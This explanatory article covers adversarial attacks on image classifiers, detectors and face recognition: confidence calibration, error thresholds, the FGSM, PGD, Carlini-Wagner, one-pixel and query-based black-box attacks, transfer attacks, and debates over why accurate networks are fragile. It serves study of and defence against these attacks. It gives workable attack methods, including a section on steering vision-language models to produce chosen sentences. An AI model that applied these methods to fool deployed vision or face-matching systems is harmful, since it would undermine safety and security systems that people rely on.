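# Adversarial attacks and recognition errors in image classifiers: how they arise and what they cost

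## What does an image classifier report, and what counts as fooling it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. Almost all classifiers now in use are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs agree with the labels that people gave to a large set of example photographs. Similar programs detect pedestrians for driver-assistance systems, compare faces at borders and in police databases, and look for guns in school camera footage.

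All image classifiers make mistakes. Many happen because the light is poor or the object is unusual. Others happen because somebody altered the picture, or the thing in front of the camera, to cause them. These deliberate alterations are called adversarial attacks. It is easier to tell the two kinds of mistake apart with some idea of what the classifier computes before it produces a label.

### From pixels to a confidence

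The network receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers for red, green and blue. These are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore contains 150,528 numbers. The network puts these through many layers of simple arithmetic and produces one number per class, called a logit. A logit can be positive or negative and has no unit; a higher one counts in favour of its class.

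A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. With logits z₁ to zₙ for n classes, the formula is

score of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a classifier with three classes assigns a photograph the logits 5 for "stop sign", 3 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". Softmax converts these to scores of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The program outputs the label with the highest score, "stop sign", and products and papers usually call the 86.7% its confidence.

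Anyone who reads "87% confident" will take it to mean an 87% chance that the label is right. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that developers would like it to mean that, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. Halving the three logits changes the scores to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Confidence drops by about 20 percentage points, while the label and the classifier's accuracy stay the same. A photograph of a bicycle would also receive three scores adding up to 1, because the formula has no option for "none of these".

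Measurement can show whether a classifier's confidence can be read as a probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, defined a classifier as calibrated if about 80 of every 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and found the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct labels. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error. It was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and only 4.9 points for a much older 5-layer design, although the older design labelled fewer images correctly. The larger network was overconfident. Guo and colleagues suggested, without claiming proof, that once a big network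 labels nearly all its training images correctly, the training procedure can still improve the score it optimizes by raising the confidences. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number, as in the halving above. They chose the number using images held back from training, and it cut the 110-layer network's error to 1.3 points.

Newer networks tend to report confidences that are too low. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in three recent designs tested on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of the images correctly with a calibration error of 0.094 (9.4 points), while an older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling again helped, reducing ConvNeXt's error to 0.016. But on heavily corrupted versions of the images, EVA, another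 recent design, had a larger calibration error with recalibration than without it. A confidence figure can therefore be interpreted only for a particular model, on images like those its developers used to check it.

Even a calibrated confidence score describes an average. A perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on one in a hundred of the images it classifies with 99% confidence, and someone who wants a confident error only needs to find or make such an image. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) first calibrated every classifier in its study, so that poor calibration could not account for the confident errors.

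### Classifying, detecting and matching faces

A classifier gives one label to the whole picture, while an object detector also locates objects by drawing rectangles, called bounding boxes, around parts of the scene and giving each a label and a score. A detector can therefore fail in ways that a classifier cannot. In a hiding attack it misses a real object, and in an appearing attack it reports an object that is not there. Hiding an object takes more work than changing a single label because the attacker has to defeat several overlapping boxes of different sizes, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

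Face recognition works differently, because no network could have a class for every person whose face it will process. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's study of how errors vary between groups, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) stress that these algorithms have no built-in representation of any particular person. The network converts each face into a list of numbers, called a template. A second step computes a similarity score for two templates, and the system reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Programs that guess a person's sex or mood from a photograph are ordinary classifiers and use a different method. People easily confuse these programs with face recognition, and much of the public argument about bias in face recognition rested on two studies that had tested programs for guessing sex. Grother and colleagues ask anyone who reports bias to state which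 class of algorithm they tested.

Face recognition has two uses, with different risks. Face verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks or a traveller holds up a passport. Face identification searches for a face in a database, without a claimed identity. According to NIST, most identification algorithms carry out a verification against every stored photograph, sort the scores and return those above the threshold, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the database. If one in 100,000 comparisons between strangers produces a false match, a search through a million photographs for someone who is not among them will return about ten wrong people on average.

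Investigators often run a search with the threshold at zero. The algorithm then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, whether or not the person sought is in the database, and a human reviewer must decide whether any of them is a match. Grother and colleagues point out that such a search has a false positive rate of 100% by design for people who are not in the database.

### What a threshold does to the errors

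The decision threshold is the score above which a system reports a match or raises an alarm. Someone has to choose it, and a choice that reduces one kind of error increases another. The table shows invented results for 1,000 comparisons at a face verification gate.

| | Gate reports a match | Gate reports no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person in both photographs | 784 | 16 (false negatives) | 800 |
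| Two different people | 10 (false positives) | 190 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, which here is 784 plus 190 out of 1,000, or 97.4%. The false negative rate is the share of true matches that the gate misses, 16 out of 800, or 2%. The false positive rate is the share of non-matching pairs that it wrongly accepts, 10 out of 200, or 5%. In face verification, NIST calls these error rates the false non-match rate and the false match rate.

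If the operator raises the threshold, the number of strangers who get through might fall from 10 to 2, while the number of rightful users rejected might rise from 16 to 24. The false positive rate would then fall from 5% to 1% and the false negative rate would rise from 2% to 3%, but the total would still be 26 errors and the accuracy 97.4%. Someone who knows only the accuracy cannot tell the strict gate from the lax one. Patrick Grother, who ran NIST's tests, told GCN (2018), a trade publication for government technology staff, that the accuracy of a face recognition algorithm does not fit into a single percentage, and that the usual way to report it is to plot the two error rates against each other. Even the two rates together do not determine how many of the reported matches are correct, since that also depends on how often impostors turn up.

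Which error matters more depends on the use. If a gate turns away a rightful user, that person can usually try again, but letting a stranger through defeats the gate's purpose. In a surveillance search, the same error, a false positive, may lead to an accusation or an arrest. NIST publishes each algorithm's false match rate at every threshold so that buyers can choose a threshold that suits their application (NIST, 2017). Thresholds can be very strict. NIST's current comparison of demographic groups, on its *FRTE Demographics* page, sets each algorithm's threshold to allow 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall.

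### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers have known since 2013 that the alteration can be too small to see when the model is a neural network. An output normally counts as wrong if it differs from what people see in the picture. Vassilev and colleagues describe cases where the model switches to a class the attacker chose while people still recognise the original one. If a vandal repaints a stop sign so thoroughly that drivers also take it for a speed limit sign, a classifier that labels it a speed limit sign has not been fooled in this sense.

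Changing enough of a picture can turn it into any other picture, so experiments limit the change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Most commonly, it is the maximum amount by which any pixel value may change. With a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, an attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can change all 150,528 values in the image by up to 8 at once. Other experiments limit the combined size of all the changes, or the number of pixels changed. Any claim about how well a model withstands attacks has to state the budget. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a specified attack and budget, so a different attack or a larger budget will give a different figure.

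An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. For face recognition, *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) calls these dodging and impersonation attacks, respectively. A dodging attack keeps the system from recognising the wearer, and an impersonation attack makes it mistake the wearer for a particular other person.

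Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal weights and, in the NIST taxonomy, its design and training data as well. Few real attackers have this much access, and researchers study the case mainly to see how a system performs against the strongest possible attacker. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights and typically can only submit images and see the answers. If the service returns a confidence with each label, the attacker can try small changes and keep those that lower the confidence in the correct class. If it returns only labels, the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build the adversarial example on a substitute model and try it on the real one; when this works, researchers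 call it transfer. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights.

Attacks also differ in where the alteration happens. A digital attack changes pixel values after the camera has formed the image, so the attacker needs access to the file or data stream. A physical attack changes the object itself or interferes with the camera, for example with a transparent film over the lens. Wei and colleagues note that cameras do not capture faint, picture-wide perturbations clearly, so physical attacks tend to be visible. The best-known form is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern confined to one area and optimised to change the model's output. Pixels within that area may take any printable colour, so the size of the patch limits the attacker, rather than a small ε.

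Real attackers may skip the optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector that identifies fraudulent web pages partly from images of them. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers relied on cropping, masking and blurring. These count as attacks because somebody made the changes to get past the model.

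### Ordinary errors, uneven errors and attacks

Ordinary errors happen by accident and are not aimed at anyone, as when a photograph is dark or an object resembles something else. Vassilev and colleagues leave these errors out of their taxonomy because they consider them flaws of design or implementation. Testing a classifier on unaltered images gives a fair estimate of how often such errors will happen, provided that the images it is used on resemble those in the test.

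Errors that no attacker caused can also fall more often on one group of people, a pattern that NIST calls a demographic differential. In the table's example, if 100 of the 200 pairs of strangers came from group A and 100 from group B, the 10 false positives might divide into 9 and 1. The false positive rate would then be 9% for group A and 1% for group B, although the overall rate is 5%. A tester has to break the results down by group, at the threshold actually in use, to find this difference. Grother and colleagues object that most academic studies hide it by comparing false negative rates at equal false positive rates, as though each group had its own threshold, when nearly all real systems apply one threshold to everybody.

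The two error rates can also differ between groups for separate reasons. False negatives depend strongly on the photograph. NIST's examples are under-exposed dark skin, over-exposed fair skin, and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or very short person. Better lighting would help with false negatives but not with false positives, which differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent. An algorithm may give strangers from one group higher similarity scores than strangers from another, which can happen when the training data contains too few faces from the first group.

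How often an attacker causes an error depends on who is trying, what they know and how much they change the image, so these errors do not have a rate in the same sense as errors on unaltered images. A test on unaltered images gives no information about how often attacks succeed, even if it includes many images and the tester carefully divides them by group. In practice, the categories can overlap. At the invented gate, an impostor from group A who claims to be someone else in that group gets through nine times in a hundred without altering anything.

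## How can a change too small to see make a classifier confidently wrong?

An attacker who changes pixels at random will rarely change the label. Successful attacks use a calculation from training. While a network trains, a program measures how wrong the network's output is with a number called the loss, which is low when the correct label gets a high score. The program then works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, and the program uses it to adjust the weights. With the weights held fixed, the same calculation can give a slope for every pixel value. Anyone who has the weights can therefore find out whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss.

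Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used this to look for the smallest change r that would make a network give a picture x a label l of their choice. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) credits them with the first demonstration that small perturbations of an image can fool deep networks. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so they minimised a sum of two terms:

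c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises a large change, and the second penalises a low score for the chosen label. The researchers ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation program, with different values of the constant c to find a small change that still produced the label.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes small changes to randomly chosen photographs that made AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network from 2012, label them "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 1.7 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The paper reports finding such a change for every image tried, on every network studied.

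The direction of a change can matter more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to 0% with changes of typical size 0.06. Random noise of typical size 1, some 16 times larger, made the digits hardly readable for people, but the network still labelled 51% of them correctly.

### One step along the gradient

Running L-BFGS for each image is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The derivation is short. Close to the original picture, the loss J behaves almost like a straight line in each pixel value:

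J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here gᵢ is the slope for pixel value i and ηᵢ is the change the attacker makes to it. The perturbation budget allows each ηᵢ to lie anywhere between −ε and +ε. Since every term stands on its own, the attacker gets the largest total by using the whole budget on every pixel value, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. This gives

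x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and ∇ₓJ for the list of slopes. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the slopes with their minus signs removed. For a targeted attack, the attacker calculates the loss for the wanted label and subtracts the step, so that this loss falls.

The best-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from 2014, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. That ε corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The network's confidence in "panda" was not very high, but high initial confidence offers little protection. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision by Guo, Qian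 and colleagues (2025), shows a robin that VGG-19 recognised with 98.23% confidence but mislabelled after one FGSM step with a budget of 4/255.

Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates over whole test sets. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a maxout network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A much simpler classifier without hidden layers got 99.9% wrong, at 79.3% confidence. These changes are easy to see, since this ε is a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 steps out of 255. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the budget on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or paper, so people can read the altered digits without difficulty. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, a budget of about a fifth of the typical spread in pixel values gave an error rate of 87.15% with 96.6%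 confidence.

### How the small changes add up

A classifier simple enough to calculate by hand shows where such confidence can come from. Suppose it labels pictures "cat" or "dog". It multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values in a picture, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, then adds the results to get a score s. Softmax turns this score into a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) for "dog". If a photograph of a cat scores −2, the classifier gives it a 12% probability of being a dog.

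With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker raises every pixel value that has a positive weight and lowers every one that has a negative weight. Each change adds 0.031 × 0.001 to the score, a tiny amount, but all 150,528 of them point the same way. Together they add

(8/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7

The score rises from −2 to about +2.7 and the probability of "dog" from 12% to 94%.

Random noise of the same size, which moves each pixel value up or down by 8/255 at random, hardly affects the score. About half the changes raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical total is (8/255) × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.012, which moves the probability by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The aligned change has 388 times the noise's effect on the score, although it moves no pixel value further. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it grows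 with the size of the picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Other researchers have disputed this explanation.

In the linear example, the attacker's pattern depends only on the weights, so the same pattern would push any other cat photograph towards "dog", provided the pixel values can still move in the required directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a real case, a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s and misclassifies 1.6% of unaltered digits. With ε = 0.25, they shifted each digit by the pattern of the weights' signs, adding or subtracting it to favour the wrong answer, and the error rate rose to 99%.

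A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a deep network misclassify most images it is added to. An attacker can compute it once and then add it to new images. The existence of such patterns suggests that the boundaries between classes have similar shapes around different images.

### Repeating the step

FGSM relies on slopes measured at the original picture. In a deep network, the slopes change as the picture changes, and a full-sized step can overshoot or head in a direction that no longer helps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

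xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where L is the loss, α is the size of one step and Π is the projection, which puts any pixel value that has left the allowed range back on its edge.

In the earlier example, a budget of 8 confines a pixel value of 120 to the range from 112 to 128. PGD starts at a random point in that range, say 125, and moves in steps of 2. If the slope is positive, the first step raises the value to 127. A second step would raise it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. If the slope then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the value to 126. PGD updates all pixel values at once and stops after a fixed number of steps or when the loss no longer rises. It can then restart from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

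A search like this could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss rose quickly and levelled off, and its final values were close together, without extreme outliers. The solutions were far apart, at angles of nearly 90 degrees to one another, so a single image has many unrelated perturbations that work about equally well. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, but concede that it might miss a few isolated perturbations that raise the loss much more. PGD is also used in defence, in adversarial training, which runs it against the network during training.

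### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the earlier question of how small a change can be and still produce a chosen label t. They designed their attack to test a defence that had stopped the existing methods. In its main version it minimises

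‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the change, ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and

f(x′) = max(largest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ)

In the earlier stop sign example, the logits are 5 for "stop sign" and 3 for "speed limit". If the attacker wants "speed limit", f starts at 5 − 3 = 2 and falls as the two logits approach each other. With κ set to 0, f stops falling once they are level, and from then on the search only reduces the size of the change. With κ set to 3, f can keep falling until "speed limit" leads by 3, where its softmax score is about 20 times that of the runner-up. The attacker can therefore use κ to choose in advance how confident the wrong answer should be.

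Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f. The worst, the standard training loss that earlier attacks had used, needed changes about three times as large as the best. When the network is highly confident in the correct label, small changes to the image barely affect its confidence scores. Carlini and Wagner measured the average slope of one loss as about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search therefore makes the search far too greedy later. Logits change much more evenly, so one value of c can work for the whole search. The attack finds a good value by trying values and narrowing the range.

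To keep the result a valid picture, the program searches over a new variable w and sets each pixel value to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w. It then rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 1/255, because an image file cannot store anything finer. Rounding can undo an attack this small. If it does, the program changes pixel values one at a time until the classifier gives the wrong label again.

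The test on Inception v3, an ImageNet network from 2015, used 1,000 photographs that the network had labelled correctly. The table gives each attack's success rate when it could make as large a change as it needed. The figure in brackets is the largest change to any pixel value, converted to a scale from 0 to 255 and averaged over successful attacks. The Carlini-Wagner figures are for a version of the attack that limits this largest change.

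| Attack | Any wrong label | Label chosen at random | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 100% (1.0) | 2% (16) | 0% |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 100% (1.0) | 99% (2.6) | 98% (7.7) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% (1.0) | 100% (1.5) | 100% (2.6) |

An attack that changed the image in one step caused an error in every photograph, but it almost never produced the label the attacker chose, even with no limit on the size of the change. Attacks that took repeated steps nearly always produced the chosen label. Carlini and Wagner also report that they could give an image any label they wanted by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change nobody could see. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

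They also warn that none of the usual measures of a change's size matches human perception exactly. Guo, Qian and colleagues list several scores that researchers now use alongside ε to judge whether people would notice a change. One is the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images.

### Changing a single pixel

An attacker can also change very few pixels, each by as much as necessary. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes an attack that changes a single pixel. It uses a method called differential evolution, which starts with 400 random guesses, each a position in the picture and a colour. In every round, the program combines existing guesses into 400 new ones, tries them on the classifier and keeps a new guess only if it does better than the one it would replace. The search runs for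 up to 100 rounds and needs only the classifier's confidence scores, not its gradients.

By altering one pixel per image, Su and colleagues changed the label of 68.7%, 72.9% and 63.5% of the images on three networks trained on CIFAR-10. However, the test images came from a version of the data set on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, in which many pictures had been blurred, rotated or otherwise degraded. The test set also included images that the networks already got wrong. Even guessing pixels and colours at random succeeded on 49.7% of the images for the first network, so many of them must already have been close to another label.

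The rates fell to 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% when the experiment was repeated on the original CIFAR-10 images, using only those the networks had labelled correctly. The average confidence in the wrong label was between 54% and 60%. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label chosen beforehand, the success rate was 6% or less.

These pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, so one pixel is about a thousandth of the image. In ImageNet photographs reduced to 227 by 227 pixels, one pixel is about one fifty-thousandth. The attack changed AlexNet's label for 16% of 150 such photographs, with an average confidence of only 23% in the wrong label. Su and colleagues gave the search no extra attempts for the larger pictures, and a longer search might succeed more often. AlexNet was also a weak classifier by later standards, and it labeled 57% of the unaltered images correctly in this test.

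A one-pixel change can still be visible. On average, the attack moved each colour value of the chosen pixel by between 123 and 158 steps out of 255, which can leave a bright dot in a tiny picture. But the result shows that an attacker does not have to spread the change over the whole image. Su and colleagues take it as evidence that a network can be fooled without many small changes adding up.

### Attacking without the weights

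FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need the target model's gradient, which someone attacking a commercial service doesn't have. The attacker usually makes the adversarial image using another network's gradient and then submits it to the service, which is called a transfer attack.

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer in their first experiments. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes, A and B, on one half. Network C had the same design as A but was trained on the other half. They then altered test digits just enough to fool A every time. The altered digits fooled B in 26.2% of cases and C in 5.9%. Random noise of the same size produced error rates of 2.6% in B and 2.4% in C, so the changes did transfer to C, but only weakly.

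When they enlarged the same changes from a typical size of 0.06 to 0.1, the rates rose steeply. The digits now fooled B in 98% of cases and C in 43%, while noise of that size still caused errors in fewer than 3%. An example that only just crosses the boundary in one network will often fall short in another, where the boundary is slightly different, so moving further past it leaves a margin. Carlini and Wagner got this margin by raising κ, and used the resulting high-confidence examples to carry an attack from an undefended network to a defended one.

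Imperceptible changes can fool a known network every time, but an outsider who develops an attack on one network and transfers it to another usually needs larger changes. The attacker can improve the odds by sending images to the target, collecting its answers and training a substitute on them. According to Guo, Qian and colleagues, knowing the target's design or having similar training data also helps considerably. Their survey describes later refinements to the basic gradient step, such as adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and using methods meant to improve transfer.

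An attacker can also estimate the gradient by querying the target model. Changing one pixel value slightly and measuring the change in confidence gives the slope for that value, but estimating the full gradient this way takes 150,528 queries for a single step. An attacker can use far fewer queries by slightly changing all the values at once in a random pattern, checking whether the confidence rises or falls, and averaging the results over many patterns. The one-pixel attack also relies on queries, and needed between 12,400 and 25,600 evaluations per image on average, depending on the network.

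*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), a preprint since replaced by a later version, describes a query attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. Although the service returned scores that appeared to be neither probabilities nor logits, the attack produced both untargeted and targeted adversarial examples. The limit on pixel changes for the untargeted example was ε = 0.1, which is about 25 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and may well be visible. Harder goals took far more queries, with an average of 3.78 million across ten examples meant to keep fooling Inception v3 when the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees.

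### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes its answer as text. Usually, an image network first converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model works from those. An attacker with the weights can calculate a slope for every pixel value through the whole chain and run PGD as before. The objective is now to raise the probability of a chosen sentence instead of the score of "gibbon". Guo, Qian and colleagues' general definition of an attack covers this case, because it applies to any task in which an attacker seeks the largest possible difference between the outputs before and after a change within the budget.

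An attacker who lacks the target's weights can use a public image network as a substitute and alter a picture until the substitute converts it into lists of numbers resembling those of a different picture. This attack also relies on transfer, because its success depends on how similarly the target's own image network converts pictures.

An attack's success is harder to define for a vision-language model than for a classifier. If the model describes the altered panda as "a small furry animal", a tester has to decide whether the attack worked. The attack on Google Cloud Vision already needed such a rule, because the service could answer "Persian cat" for a tabby, and the attack's designers did not count such near misses as successes. Any report of a success rate against a vision-language model should therefore state the judging rule as well as the budget. The rates for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and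 Inception v3, all released between 2012 and 2015, are not a substitute for rates measured on vision-language models.

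## Why are accurate networks so easy to mislead?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, that correctly labeled 95.25% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Under a PGD attack it got every one wrong, although the total change allowed was only enough to move each pixel value by about 2.3 steps out of 255. Researchers have looked for the cause in the network's arithmetic, the training photographs, the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, and the way networks store what they learn.

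### Near-linear networks

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the near-linearity of networks, which lets many tiny changes add up, and the success of FGSM supports this view. But Ilyas and colleagues point out that near-linearity doesn't explain why some adversarial examples lie where the straight-line approximation fails, or why less linear networks have not turned out to be more robust. The one-pixel attack doesn't fit this view either.

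Linearity also does not explain why training produces weights that respond to such faint patterns. A nearly linear network could in principle respond mainly to ears and tails, and an attacker would then have to alter them visibly.

### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues look for the answer in the photographs. A feature, in their terms, is any number that a program can calculate from a picture, such as how furry it looks, shifted so that its average is zero. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

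average of y · f(x) > 0

which means that f tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is robust if it remains useful when an attacker picks the worst change δ within the budget for each picture:

average of the smallest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network predict the correct label, but a small, deliberate change to the image can make that feature indicate the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards the use of any predictive feature, so a network may rely on a faint texture as much as on an animal's tail. An attacker can then mislead the network by altering the texture without changing the tail.

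To find out whether real photographs contain such features, the researchers built training sets whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they used PGD to alter a photograph of a dog slightly until a standard network labelled it "frog", then saved it with that label, although it still looked like a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the altered pictures alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They chose each new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that every dog became a "frog" and every frog a "horse". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of the ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs and birds.

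| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled, random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a network that had learned the visible shapes would label a normal dog as a frog and score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come from the perturbations, which were the only part of the pictures that matched the labels.

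The opposite experiment removed non-robust features from the data. For each training photograph, the researchers changed an unrelated picture until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same numbers for both, then gave the changed picture the photograph's label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.85% robust accuracy under the attack that had reduced the standard network to zero. When they used a standard network to build the set instead, the figures were 87.68% and 0%. The training method was the same in both cases, so vulnerability depends partly on the training data.

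### What the published replies found

The online machine learning journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently rebuilt the experiment with relabelled pictures and got the same effect.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He trained a simple classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-class pictures, so robust features may account for part of that result. It reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule pictures, so he found no sign that robust features had leaked into those.

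Eric Wallace showed that a new network can also learn from other wrongly labelled pictures, such as ones labelled with another network's ordinary mistakes. This suggests that the new network is simply copying the old one. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that it copies features, but argue that these features must work on real photographs, or the new network would do badly in the test.

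Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no such features. His attack pushes the target network towards a wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the correct one:

loss of target network for the wrong label + average loss of the ten others for the correct label

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD produced the chosen wrong label in 99.6% of cases on the target network and 52.1% on a freshly trained network. Nakkiran's attack succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the target but only 0.8% on a fresh network. A new network trained on his relabelled examples classified 2.5% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary PGD examples.

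He also produced the weakness in a task with no fragile patterns. The pictures were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could solve the task and withstand a budget of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when he trained a ResNet18 until it reproduced nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a budget of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust if he stopped training after one pass through the data. Overfitting, in which a network memorises accidents of its training data, was enough to make it vulnerable.

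Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, a paper from 2026, distinguishes examples that use such features from those that exploit blind spots in one set of weights, which it calls "adversarial bugs". The useful features matter more to an attacker who lacks the target's weights, because bugs like Nakkiran's hardly transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues had already trained five network designs on their relabelled pictures and found that the designs that learned most from the pictures were also the easiest to fool with transferred examples.

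### The geometry of large spaces

Some researchers argue that concentration of measure makes the problem unavoidable for any classifier. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes this property as most of the probability lying very close to every large enough set of points.

Suppose that pictures were points scattered evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, and that a classifier got 1% of them wrong. The errors would be hardest to reach if they all lay together in one round cap, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Even then, half of all points would lie within about

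2.33 / √150,528 ≈ 0.006

of an error, while two random points would typically be 1.4 apart. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million would only double that distance, to 0.012.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a limit of this sort for a simple synthetic dataset, linking any model's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest error. The networks they trained came close to the limit, so their small error rates on ordinary inputs were enough to explain their vulnerability on that dataset. According to Ilyas and colleagues, this paper and *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, show that for certain distributions of data, every boundary between classes passes close to a large share of the inputs.

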